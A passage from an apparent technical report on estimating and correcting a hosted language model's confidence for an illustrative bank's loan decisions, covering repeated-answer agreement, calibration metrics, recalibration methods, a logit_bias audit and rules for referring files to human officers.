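When the total in step 4 is below 100%, the original figure does not change. A separate language program reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat one another or do not contradict the original answer.

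Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested DINCO with small open models on trivia questions, and with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA. Compared with the next best method, DINCO lowered calibration error by an average of 0.099 on the trivia questions and 0.092 on SimpleQA. With 10 calls per question, it did better than asking the same question 100 times.

DINCO assumes that a model inflates its confidence in rival answers by about the same factor. A yes-or-no decision has only one rival answer, which gives DINCO less information, so the bank would do better to apply it to extracted figures. DINCO also does little to correct overconfidence in a wrong answer when the model states low confidence in the right one. If the model had stated 5% for each of $3,400 and $3,600, the total would have been 100% and the 90% would not have changed.

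*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) reports that widely used confidence methods violate basic conditions for consistent probabilities while appearing well calibrated. A method with a good calibration score can therefore still produce the kind of contradiction that DINCO is meant to detect.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Hosted models can give different answers to the same input. This variation makes testing harder, but it can also serve as a confidence signal. The bank sends the same file several times and measures how often the answers agree.

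Suppose one file, sent ten times, gets eight approvals and two declines. The agreement is 80%. Researchers often use entropy instead, which is zero when all the answers match and grows as they spread out. Here the entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or about 0.50, compared with 0.69 for an even split. With only two possible answers, both measures rank files in the same order.

The 80% agreement across ten answers estimates how often the model approves the file, not the chance that approval is right, which depends on the policy. Suppose this is the file with the bonus, and the model approves it in eight runs by averaging the payslips and declines it in two by leaving out the bonus. If the policy requires a decline, the majority answer is wrong. Sending the file 1,000 times would estimate the approval rate more precisely, but approval would still be wrong.

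The temperature setting also affects agreement. At a low temperature, the model picks its most probable words more often, so agreement might rise from 80% to 100%. The file and the policy would be the same, so the rise could not mean that the approval had become certain. The bank may not control this setting, since Microsoft also lists temperature among the features that reasoning models do not support.

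Ten answers are also a small sample, so eight approvals are compatible with an underlying approval rate of about 44% to 97%.

To find out how often an eight-to-two majority is right, the bank has to look at reviewed files that split the same way. If the majority was right on 65 of 100 such files, the majority answer on the next such file has roughly a 65% chance of being right. The figure could just as well be 90%.

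For free text, counting identical answers would exaggerate the disagreement, because a model can word the same conclusion in many ways. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning before calculating the entropy. A common rule groups two answers if each implies the other, and a smaller language model is used to check this. Suppose the bank asks ten times whether an applicant's job is secure. Six replies say in various words that it is, three say that his depot is closing and one says that the file is inconclusive. The groups have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, which gives an entropy of about 0.90. If the bank treated all ten wordings as different answers, it would get 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers.

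Grouping answers by meaning adds nothing when they are already labels such as "approve". *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) compared plain answer entropy with semantic entropy, using five answers to each of 130 prompts. Both measures had an AUC of about 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The results were bound to be close because the researchers grouped answers by exact match, which they acknowledge makes the two measures practically equivalent.

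The AUC varied by task, from 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.680 on school mathematics to 0.963 on prompts with a formatting rule, such as writing a sentence without digits. For the formatting prompts, a program first marked each reply as obeying or breaking the rule, and the researchers measured agreement among those marks. The signal was therefore based on data that already showed whether each reply was correct. The bank has no such program for judging letters, so the two lower figures are a better guide to what it could expect.

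Mbacke and colleagues tested repeated answers with a larger sample of 21 answers per question. The table gives GPT-4.1's AUC for the best of three measures of agreement in meaning.

| Questions | Type of answer | Stated confidence | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | Four options | 0.895 | 0.653 |
| CommonsenseQA | Five options | 0.743 | 0.645 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | Free text | 0.715 | 0.709 |
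| SimpleQA (hard facts) | Free text | 0.632 | 0.769 |

A choice between "approve" and "decline" looks more like the first two rows, where using 20 extra calls per question to collect repeated answers produced a worse ranking than asking the model to state its confidence. Extracting an income figure looks more like the last two. But answer format cannot be the whole explanation, because repeated answers did better than stated confidence on CommonsenseQA for GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in the same family.

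Repeating calls costs money and takes time. Ten answers per file would mean 9,000 more calls a month for the bank, each with the whole file attached. At five cents a call, that is $450 a month, probably less than the value of the officers' time it could save if the signal works. The bank could make fewer calls by repeating them only for files that pass its fixed checks and fall near the debt limit.

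### Changes under rewording

The bank can also reword the input, rather than repeat it unchanged, and use the amount of variation in the answers as a confidence score. A metamorphic test makes the same comparison but returns a pass or a fail.

Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, combined six sources of variation:

- drawing several answers to the unchanged prompt;
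- translating the text into French and back;
- reordering sentences that contain names;
- repeating such a sentence;
- removing common words such as "the";
- splitting a long answer into parts and checking whether they contradict each other.

For the first five, they counted the different meanings among the answers and measured how much the wording overlapped. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns such measurements into a probability, on answers already marked right or wrong. In some cases its AUC was more than 10% higher than that of earlier methods. A predictor trained on one language model's answers also worked on another's for the same set of questions, which could help a bank that has to change models. The language models in the study, including GPT-4, are now old.

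The changes must preserve the meaning. Pedapati and colleagues checked this with a language program, which classified the altered version as implied by the original text more than 99% of the time. But their test text came from encyclopedia articles, and small wording changes are more likely to alter the meaning of a loan file. Standard lists of common words include "before" and "after", so removing the listed words could turn "income before tax" into "income tax". The bank could more safely reorder the bank statements or present the same payslip in another layout. It would need to call the model several times per file for each kind of change.

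Rewording a prompt can change the confidence score. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that methods with good calibration or ranking were not necessarily robust to rewording, and did not necessarily give different scores to answers with different meanings. Before relying on any score, the bank should reword a few dozen files and check that the score stays about the same when the decision is unchanged.

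### Predictors trained on past answers

The bank can also train a small program of its own to predict when the hosted model will be wrong. The program runs outside the model and needs only past files and replies.

Zollo and colleagues train a program to predict how often a model's answers will agree, without knowing which past answers were right. They draw two or more answers to each past question and record whether the answers agree. A single comparison is weak evidence about one file, but patterns emerge over many files. Suppose 50 past files include a letter about a change of job, and the model's two answers differ on 20 of them. The program learns to expect about 60% agreement on the next file of that kind, and it can report this after a single call to the model. A second step uses new pairs of answers to adjust the program's scores to match the observed agreement rates.

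The tests covered nine reasoning models and five sets of questions, in 36 combinations. The table gives the averages, including those for the version that uses no information from inside the model.

| Signal | Answers per new question | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked for separately | 2 | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Token probability of the whole reply | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
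| Program trained on agreement | 1 | 0.083 | 0.705 |
| Program trained on right and wrong answers | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |

The program trained on agreement is much better calibrated than stated confidence, but it ranks answers far less well than 100 fresh repetitions do. Training it took only about 1,400 answers to 400 past questions. For the bank, that is less than a sixth of the extra calls it would need each month to send every file ten times, and no officer would have to review anything. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for a leading hosted model. Calibration also worsened when the new questions came from a different dataset, so it may worsen at a bank whose applicants change.

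Mbacke and colleagues start with past questions on which the model's answers have been marked right or wrong. For each new question, their program takes existing scores, such as stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers, and counts how many of the 20 most similar past questions the model got right. A logistic regression or a random forest, which averages many decision trees, combines the scores and the count into a probability that the new answer is right.

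Across three sizes of GPT-4.1 and four sets of questions, the combined score had a higher AUC than both stated confidence and repeated answers in 11 of 12 cases. Its average gain over the better of the two was about 0.03. On SimpleQA, the combined score cut GPT-4.1's calibration error from 0.325 to 0.040. It also outperformed a rival trained program by a wide margin, but that comparison is weak because the researchers ran the rival with its default settings, and the rival often ranked answers worse than chance.

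Much of the benefit depended on the 21 repeated answers. When Mbacke and colleagues left those out and combined only stated confidence with the record on similar questions, the AUC was on average just 0.015 higher than for stated confidence alone.

The bank would also struggle to supply enough reviewed cases. The smallest of the four datasets had 4,326 questions, and reviewing that many loan files would take more than 2,000 hours. Loan files also share much of their wording, so a search for similar text might match applicants by employer or town. The bank could instead give its program a few facts that plausibly affect errors, such as how much the payslips vary, how many debts the credit report lists and whether the file contains a letter.

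The signals place different demands on the bank:

| Signal | What the bank needs | Calls per new file | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | A provider that returns logprobs, often only with reasoning off | 1 | Near certainty after written reasoning; shifts when instructions change |
| Stated confidence | One more line of instructions | 1 | A few high values, whatever the file |
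| DINCO | Plausible rival answers | About 10 | Few rivals for a yes-or-no decision |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Answers that vary | 5 to 100 in these studies | High agreement on a repeated mistake |
| Rewording | Changes that keep the meaning, and reviewed files to train on | Several per kind of change | Altered meaning; repeated mistakes |
| Program trained on agreement | Past files without reviewed decisions | 1 | Repeated mistakes; new kinds of applicant |
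| Program trained on reviewed decisions | Many files with known right answers | 1, or more if it uses repeated answers | Errors too rare or too new to appear in training |

### Mistakes that repetition cannot reveal

If the model averages the payslips every time it reads the file with the bonus, it will approve the loan ten times out of ten. Agreement will be 100% and the entropy zero. Reordering the bank statements will not help, because the mistake does not depend on their order. A program trained on agreement will assign high confidence to files like this one because they produce steady answers. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers agreement and not correctness.

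Suppose the model gives the same answer all ten times on 60 of its 100 wrong decisions and on 810 of its 900 right ones. If the bank refers every file on which the ten answers differ, officers will reread 130 files and find 40 errors. Of the 870 unanimous decisions, 60 will still be wrong, or 6.9%. That is lower than the 10% error rate across all 1,000 decisions, but more repetitions will not remove those 60 errors. The error rate among unanimous answers can be higher in practice, as it was for the medical answers in *Unanimously Wrong*.

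Only information from outside the model can expose a consistent mistake. A fixed check can reveal a missing debt, and reviewed decisions can reveal mistakes that reviewers have seen before. Suppose the validator's 300 files include 25 whose payslips vary by more than 10%, and the model was wrong on 10 of them. A program trained on those reviews could give the next such file a confidence of about 60%, even if the model approves it ten times in a row with 90% confidence each time. With only 25 examples, the true figure could be anywhere from about 39% to 79%, but even 79% is well below the model's 90%.

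## Measuring and correcting confidence from outside

The invented bank can check how well the hosted model's stated confidence matches its accuracy using only the model's replies and a set of files for which reviewers have determined the right decision. Suppose officers have reread one month's 1,000 files, which takes 500 hours, and sorted them by the model's stated confidence (all the bank's figures are illustrative).

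| Stated confidence | Files | Right | Share right | Gap | 95% margin on share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 570 | 95% | 4 points | ±1.7 points |
| 95% | 300 | 258 | 86% | 9 points | ±3.9 points |
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 72% | 18 points | ±8.8 points |

The model is right on 900 files, or 90%, but its average stated confidence is 96.9%. It is overconfident at every level, and most of all when it states 90%. The table has only three rows because, as Merdjanovska and colleagues found, models tend to state few distinct confidence values.

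The margins come from the usual formula for a proportion, 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of files the model got right and n is the number of files. All three gaps are larger than their margins, so the overconfidence is unlikely to be due to chance. But the true share right among files with 90% confidence could plausibly be from 63% to 81%.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases:

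ECE = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the total number of cases. Group k contains nₖ of them, with average confidence cₖ, and the model is right in a share aₖ of that group. For the bank, the formula gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 18 = 6.9 percentage points.

If a score takes many different values, the tester has to group them into ranges, usually called bins. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 15 bins of equal width. The choice of bins matters because opposite errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose half the files in a bin have 91% confidence and are right 97% of the time, while the other half have 97% confidence and are right 91% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 94%, so the calibration error is zero, although the score is wrong for every file and ranks the two halves in the wrong order.

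Calibration error also doesn't measure ranking ability, so the model that returns 90% for every file would score zero, the best possible score. Because it is an average, a large gap in a small group can have little effect on it. The files at 90% confidence are 18 points off but add only 1.8 points to the total. Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which would be 18 points here.

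Chance raises the measured calibration error, because random gaps in either direction count as positive. Even if the stated values for the three groups (95%, 86% and 72%) had been exactly right, the measured error would average about 1.3 points in a sample of 1,000 files and about 2.3 points in a sample of 300. A bank that compares two models on small samples could easily mistake a chance difference in measured error for a real one.

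### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

For file i, cᵢ is the confidence and yᵢ is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. A right decision at 99% confidence adds 0.0001 to the sum, while a wrong decision at 99% adds 0.9801.

The bank's model scores 0.0914. By this measure, the bank would do slightly better to ignore the model's stated confidence and assume 90% on every file, which would score 0.0900. But the stated figures do contain some information, since they score 0.69 on the pairs measure of ranking ability, compared with 0.5 for a constant.

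The Brier score combines two parts. The first measures miscalibration and is the weighted average of the squared gaps, here 0.0066. The second, here 0.0848, is what would remain if the bank corrected each confidence value perfectly. It falls only if the confidence score separates right decisions from wrong ones more sharply or the model makes fewer errors. The bank's model has a worse Brier score than the constant because it is worse on the first part by more than it is better on the second.

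A single Brier score is not enough to tell which part caused a bad result. The score can also look good only because errors are rare. A model that is wrong on 2% of files and always reports 98% confidence scores 0.0196, although its confidence does not help find the errors. The bank should therefore report the Brier score next to the score a constant confidence would get, along with the calibration error and the table.

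### Three ways to correct the figures

The simplest correction replaces each stated confidence with the share of decisions at that confidence that reviewers found correct. The bank's software would change 99% to 95%, 95% to 86% and 90% to 72%. Confidence in the approval of the applicant with the one-off bonus would fall from 90% to 72%. When scores take many values, histogram binning groups them into bins and corrects each bin the same way.

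Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve instead of treating each value separately. Guo and colleagues describe it as a logistic regression on the model's raw output. From outside, the bank can use the stated confidence in its place:

1. Convert each stated confidence c to log-odds, z = ln(c ÷ (1 − c)). This gives 4.60 for 99%, 2.94 for 95% and 2.20 for 90%.
2. Find the numbers a and b for which 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(az + b)) best fits the reviewed decisions. Here a is about 0.79 and b about −0.63.
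3. Put each stated confidence through the formula. The corrected values are 95.2%, 84.5% and 75.1%.

The curve gives 75% rather than 72% for the smallest group because the other 900 files also influence it. This improves the estimate if accuracy changes smoothly with stated confidence, but worsens it otherwise. The curve also covers values that the reviewers never saw. If the model outputs 97% next month, logistic scaling returns 89%, while the frequency table has no entry. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the bank would have to cap it slightly below 100% before scaling.

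Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises. It finds the step function that best fits the outcomes and never decreases. Accuracy in the bank's table already rises with confidence, so isotonic regression would return the same 72%, 86% and 95%. But suppose the last 100 files had been 40 at 88% confidence, with 30 right, and 60 at 90%, with 42 right. Accuracy would then fall from 75% to 70% as confidence rose, so isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give both their combined accuracy of 72%.

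### Why temperature scaling needs raw scores

Temperature scaling is similar to logistic scaling but simpler. The tester divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers (its logits) by a single number, T, before the model turns them into probabilities. A value above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together and makes the model less confident. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

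Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on image and document classifiers. For one image model, it cut calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for histogram binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. Correction can also make calibration worse, as when histogram binning raised the error on a set of news articles from an already low 0.85% to 1.75%. These networks differ greatly from today's language models, but the results are a good reason to try a simple correction before a complicated one.

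A customer who cannot see the logits cannot use temperature scaling in its usual form. The model's stated confidence is not a substitute for the logits, because the model writes it as text rather than computing it from the logits of "approve" and "decline". Changing the temperature setting in the provider's interface would have no predictable effect on the stated figure.

The bank can imitate the method by dividing the log-odds of the stated confidence by T, which is logistic scaling with b fixed at zero. The best T for the table is about 1.6, which gives corrected values of 94%, 86% and 79%. With only one number to adjust, the method cannot bring the last group down to 72% without making the others too low.

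### Testing the correction on new files

On the 1,000 files used to build it, the frequency table has a calibration error of zero by construction, so the bank has to test it on new files. Suppose officers review another 500:

| Stated confidence | Corrected confidence | New files | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 300 | 282 | 94% |
| 95% | 86% | 150 | 132 | 88% |
| 90% | 72% | 50 | 34 | 68% |

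On these files, the stated confidence figures have a calibration error of 7.3 points, and the corrected ones have an error of 1.6. Perfectly calibrated figures would show an error of about 1.8 points by chance on a sample this small, so the test detects no remaining miscalibration. The correction also lowers the Brier score from 0.0951 to 0.0876, which is better than the 0.0932 from always stating 90%.

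The correction leaves the files in the same order, so ranking ability does not change. If officers have time to reread only 100 files, they should choose the same ones with either set of figures. However, the corrected figures give a manager who reads "72%" a realistic idea of how many of those decisions are wrong.

### What no correction can promise

The test on 500 files is evidence about only one bank's applicants and one model. A correction with a guarantee that holds for any population of applicants and any model would be better. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) identifies which correction methods can have such a guarantee. These "distribution-free" guarantees require reviewed and future cases to come from the same population, but assume nothing about what that population looks like.

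They proved that if a method always gives different scores different corrected values, nobody can guarantee that its error will shrink towards zero for every population and every scoring model as the number of reviewed cases grows. This rules out such a guarantee for logistic scaling and temperature scaling.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a score has so many decimal places that no two files ever share one. The bank sees a single outcome for each score, and half of the decisions turn out right. Every decision might have had a 50% chance of being right, or decisions at some scores might always be right and those at others always wrong, with no pattern to which is which. The records would look the same either way, so the bank could not tell whether the correct confidence is 50% at every score or 0% at some and 100% at others. More files would not help, because each would have a new score.

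Fitting a smooth curve avoids this difficulty by assuming that similar scores have similar accuracy. That assumption is usually reasonable, and logistic or temperature scaling can still work well in practice, but the proof shows that their success depends on an assumption that cannot be fully checked from the data.

Grouping files avoids the difficulty without that assumption, because the bank then sees many outcomes for each value. Gupta and colleagues prove error bounds for histogram binning that hold for every group at once. For the bank's three groups, their formula gives 95% bounds of about 5, 12 and 30 points. These are much wider than the margins in the first table, partly because the formula is general. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, which also covers all three groups at once, puts the true accuracy in the last group between about 60% and 82%.

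General guarantees can require far more cases than a correction needs in practice. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, calculated that an earlier guarantee for ten bins required about 17,500 reviewed cases to ensure an error of at most 10 points with 90% probability. Reading that many cases would take the bank 8,750 hours. They considered the figure very conservative, and proved a tighter guarantee for a version of histogram binning that uses the same cases to set the bins and to measure accuracy in them. On credit-default data with 1,000 cases, this version gave values within 5 points of the observed frequency for about 79% of test cases, compared with 63% when they used separate cases for each step.

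A buyer should also check whether a guarantee covers an average case or every confidence value, a distinction Gupta and Ramdas make formally. The bank's uncorrected figures are within 9 points of the truth for 90% of files, but for the other 10%, which are the files at 90% confidence, the error is 18 points. The 9-point figure is therefore misleading for anyone deciding what to do with those files.

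### Few errors to learn from

The 1,000 reviewed files contain only 100 wrong decisions, and that number limits how precise the correction can be. If the validator had reviewed 300 files in the same proportions, only 30 would have had a stated confidence of 90%, and the margin of error on their accuracy would have been 16 points instead of 8.8.

Reviewing more files takes calendar time as well as labour. To reduce the margin of error for that group to 4 points, officers would need about 480 files at 90% confidence. Only 100 arrive each month, so the bank would have to wait almost five months even with unlimited staff.

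Agreement between repeated answers can partly replace missing reviews. Zollo and colleagues fit their confidence scores to agreement rates and show that the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the gap between confidence and agreement plus the gap between agreement and accuracy. More repeated answers can shrink only the first gap. If confidence is within 2 points of agreement but the model is right 15 points less often than its answers agree, confidence could differ from accuracy by as much as 17 points. The bank needs reviewed files to measure the second gap.

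### Reviewers who make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the reviewers are always right. Suppose they reach the wrong answer on 3% of files, at random. A group in which the model is right 99% of the time would then appear to be right only 96% of the time. The bank would lower an accurate confidence of 99% to 96%, and reviewing more files in the same way would only make it more certain of the wrong figure.

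Having two officers read each file, and a third settle disagreements, reduces this error but at least doubles the labour. The extra review matters most for the highest confidence values, where reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the model's. If the officers disagree because the policy is ambiguous, rereading cannot produce a correct figure until somebody clarifies it.

### Groups of applicants and a changing mix

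A correction can be right on average but wrong for particular groups of applicants. Suppose the 600 files at 99% confidence include 540 from salaried employees, of which 522 are right, and 60 from seasonal workers, of which 48 are right. The corrected confidence for all 600 is 95%, but the model is right on 97% of the salaried files and only 80% of the seasonal ones. Correcting each group separately would fix this in principle. With only 60 seasonal files, though, the 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and dividing the files further by region or loan size would leave groups too small to use.

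The same difference makes the correction wrong when the mix of applicants changes. If seasonal workers grow from 10% to 40% of the files at 99% confidence, accuracy on those files falls from 95% to 0.6 × 96.7% + 0.4 × 80% = 90%. The old correction is now 5 points too high, even though neither the model nor its accuracy on either type of applicant has changed.

The bank can adjust for this by giving the seasonal files more weight when it recalculates the table. Gupta and colleagues prove that this preserves the guarantee if the bank knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become and accuracy on each kind stays the same. If the bank cannot work out how the mix has changed, they consider the problem hopeless without further assumptions. Reweighting would also fail if the new seasonal workers used a payroll service whose payslips the model often misreads, because the old seasonal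 files would no longer represent them.

### A provider's update

The correction applies only to the version of the model it was measured on. Suppose a new version outputs 99% confidence on 800 files a month instead of 600, and 736 of those 800 decisions are right. The bank's software would still turn 99% into 95%, although only 92% of those decisions are now right. Overall accuracy might not have changed, so a check of accuracy alone could miss the problem. Providers can change a model without notice, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* also warns, so the bank may not know when its correction no longer applies.

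If the bank's reviewers recorded the right decision for each of the 1,000 files, and not just whether the old version got it right, the bank can rerun the same files on the new version, as with the sentinel set, and build a new table the same day. At five cents a call, the rerun costs $50.

### An audit through the logit_bias setting

*Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias* (September 2026) describes a way to measure the calibration of token probabilities that a provider hides. A later version is titled *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026).

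The method relies on logit_bias, a setting in some interfaces that lets a customer add a chosen number to the logit of a particular token. At the bank, it could work like this:

1. The bank asks whether the policy requires approval and tells the model to reply only A for yes or B for no. It sets the temperature to zero and adds 50 to the logits of both A and B, so that the model will not choose any other token.
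2. To find out whether the hidden probability of A is at least 90%, the bank also subtracts ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.20, from the logit of A.
3. If the hidden probability is 93%, the logit of A was originally 2.59 above that of B, so A still wins. If the probability is 85%, the lead was only 1.73, and the model replies B.

Each call therefore shows whether one hidden probability is above or below one threshold. Repeated calls could narrow it down further, but Plaud and colleagues make only one call per case and use different thresholds for different cases. To estimate the calibration error for probabilities between 80% and 90%, they compare the cases tested at 80% with the separate cases tested at 90% and infer what lies in between from the difference. The method treats every probability in that range as 85%, the midpoint.

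They can also estimate the Brier score by drawing a random threshold for each case. A case adds to the score only if the hidden probability and the right answer fall on opposite sides of the threshold. On average, the estimate equals the Brier score that someone with full access would calculate. A related calculation finds the best value of T for temperature scaling.

The researchers tested the method on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions, some of them converted from multiple choice. Because the models were open, the researchers could compare the results with the true probabilities. On 4,000 trial calls, the replies always matched the thresholds, so they simulated the remaining calls from the known probabilities. In six of eight combinations of model and question set, the method estimated calibration error closer to the full-access figure than the other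 methods that use one call per case. With 1,024 reviewed questions, the temperature it found gave on average over 98% of the improvement that full access would have given.

Because each call gives so little information, the proven rates imply that halving the typical error in the calibration estimate takes about 32 times as many cases, compared with 8 times for someone who can see the probabilities. In theory, wide ranges also work better when cases are few. With ten ranges, every probability between 90% and 100% counts as 95%. Most of the bank's files are in that range, and the audit could not distinguish those at 99% from those at 95%.

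The loss of precision is much smaller for the Brier score. If the hidden probabilities matched the stated values in the bank's first table, the 95% margin on a Brier score from 1,000 files would be about 0.020 instead of 0.017. The bank could make up the difference by reviewing about 1,450 files instead of 1,000.

The audit requires an interface that offers logit_bias, and Plaud and colleagues acknowledge that some do not. Microsoft still lists it in the reference for its hosted OpenAI models but has also listed it among the settings that reasoning models do not support. Providers have a reason to withdraw it, because earlier researchers used repeated calls of this kind to recover hidden logits.

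Even where the setting works, the audit leaves several things unmeasured:

- It covers the probability of a one-token answer. It does not cover stated confidence, extracted figures or free text, or a decision that the model reaches after writing out its reasoning. A bank that normally lets the model reason first would be auditing a different way of answering.
- It gives a result for a whole set of files, but only a single yes or no about any one of them. The bank still would not know the hidden probability for the applicant with the bonus.
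- It needs the right answer for every file, so the officers' 500 hours of reading remain.

The hidden probability also depends on details unrelated to the loan. When the researchers swapped the meanings of A and B, the probability of the same answer moved by an average of 23 percentage points for one model and 4 for another. They assigned the letters at random so that the effect would average out over the whole set, but this does not remove it from an individual file.

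### Opacity or scarce labels?

A bank with full access to its model could use the logits for temperature scaling, get a finer score than three stated values and measure the calibration of token probabilities directly. But Guo and colleagues had full access to their networks, and every correction they describe still requires a separate set of cases with known answers, drawn from the same population as future cases.

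Full access would not have changed the first table, because the stated confidence and the right decisions are visible from outside. The margin of 8.8 points would be the same, as would the effects of reviewers' mistakes and the small number of seasonal workers. Changing conditions also affect models that researchers can inspect. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration got worse when the test data differed from the training data.

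The most damaging effect of opacity is that it limits how long the bank can rely on its reviews. Collecting 480 files at 90% confidence takes five months. A bank that runs its own copy of the model can keep it unchanged for that long, but a rented model may change partway through, so the bank may have to start again or may unknowingly combine files from two versions. The bank can avoid much of this problem by keeping the reviewed files and rerunning them after a change, as long as it finds out about the change.

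Most of the difficulty in calibrating the loan model's confidence comes from scarce labels and changing applicants, and would remain even if the provider published the weights. Hidden probabilities and unannounced updates could be the main obstacles for a task with plentiful, reliable answers, such as sorting documents that staff file correctly anyway. For loans, an extra 100 hours of careful reviewing, aimed at the confidence values and applicants with the fewest reviewed files, would probably improve the bank's figures more than access to the logits would.

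## Deciding which cases the model may settle alone

The invented bank has two pieces of evidence about the hosted model's decision on each loan file: the model's stated confidence, corrected against reviewed files, and the result of the fixed checks. The model is wrong on 5% of its most confident decisions and on 4.3% of the decisions that pass the checks (all the bank's figures are illustrative). Using both pieces of evidence together lowers the error rate to about 2% on more than half of the files.

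### Joining confidence and checks

After correction, the model is right on 95% of the 600 files where it states 99% confidence, 86% of the 300 at 95%, and 72% of the 100 at 90%. The checks flag 60% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones. For the 600 most confident files, the calculation is:

1. 30 decisions are wrong. The checks flag 18 of them and pass 12.
2. 570 decisions are right. The checks flag 11.4 of them on average and pass 558.6.
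3. The checks pass 570.6 files in total, so the chance of error is 12 ÷ 570.6, or 2.1%.

With an error rate e in the group, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f, the general formula is e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]. The same steps give the other two rows:

| Stated confidence | Files that pass | Wrong among them | Chance of error if passed | Chance of error if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
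| 99% | 571 | 12 | 2.1% | 61% |
| 95% | 270 | 17 | 6.2% | 83% |
| 90% | 82 | 11 | 13.7% | 92% |

A flagged decision is more likely wrong than right even at 99% confidence, so the bank should refer every flagged file to an officer. The model approved the applicant with the one-off bonus at 90% confidence, so the chance of error would be 13.7% even if that decision passed every check.

The calculation assumes that the checks catch the same share of wrong decisions at every confidence level, and that the false-alarm rate is also constant. This could easily be untrue. The checks catch none of the errors that come from misjudged letters, and the model may be most confident about those. If the checks caught only 9 of the 30 wrong decisions in the top group, 21 would pass and the chance of error would be 3.6% instead of 2.1%. The overall catch rate would still be 60% if the checks caught 51 of the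 other 70.

The bank can test the assumption by running the checks on the 1,000 reviewed files and comparing the two rates across the groups. A split of 9 out of 30 against 51 out of 70 would almost never occur by chance. A split of 15 out of 30 against 45 out of 70 would not be convincing evidence of a difference, even though it would put the top group's error rate at 2.6%. Counting the errors among accepted decisions directly is safer because it doesn't depend on the assumption.

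### Two policies

Under the stricter policy, the bank acts on the model's decision only if the stated confidence is 99% and the checks pass. The looser policy also lets the bank act at 95% if the checks pass.

| | 99% only | 99% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by the model | 571 (57%) | 840 (84%) |
| Wrong among those settled | 12 (2.1%) | 29 (3.4%) |
| Referred to officers | 429 | 160 |
| Officers' time | 215 hours | 80 hours |

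The 3.4% is an average over groups with different error rates, so the bank should compare the policies on the 270 files they treat differently, where the error rate is 6.2%. If an officer spends half an hour on each file, at $30 per half hour, referring those files costs about $8,100 and exposes 17 errors, or about $480 per error. The stricter policy is worthwhile if an average error costs the bank more than that.

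The general rule is to refer a case when its chance of error times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of a referral. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this trade-off to work by Chow in 1970. By this rule, the looser policy is best if an error costs between about $220 and $480, and the stricter one is best if it costs between $480 and $1,430. Above $1,430, the bank should refer every file.

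A wrong approval might cost a bank $700 on average in extra defaults, and a wrong decline $300 in lost profit. If both kinds of decision were wrong equally often, the bank would save money by letting the model settle declines alone more readily than approvals. But the $300 doesn't include the loss to the applicant who is wrongly refused, so a bank that counts only its own costs will refer too few declines to a human reviewer.

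A better confidence score can save more labour than a more accurate model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On the bank's 1,000 files, the lower review rate would save 48 hours a month.

### A bound on accepted errors

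The bank estimated the 2.1% from the same files it used to correct the confidence figures. Suppose officers review a fresh month of files and find 12 errors among the 571 that the stricter policy accepts. The Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, gives the highest error rate at which 12 or fewer errors would occur 5% of the time. Here that upper bound is about 3.4%.

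The bank could therefore promise its board an error rate below 4%, but not below 3%, even though the measured rate is 2.1%. To support a 3% limit at the same measured rate, officers would have to review about 1,000 accepted files, almost two months' worth. For the looser policy, 29 errors among 840 files give an upper bound on the error rate of about 4.7%.

The bound holds only if the bank chose the policy before looking at these files. Otherwise the chosen threshold will tend to look better than it is because of chance, as the best of the lending team's 20 versions of the instructions did. A 95% bound is too low in up to 5% of samples, so with 20 independent thresholds the chance that at least one bound is too low could reach 64%. The chance is lower for real thresholds because they share most of their files.

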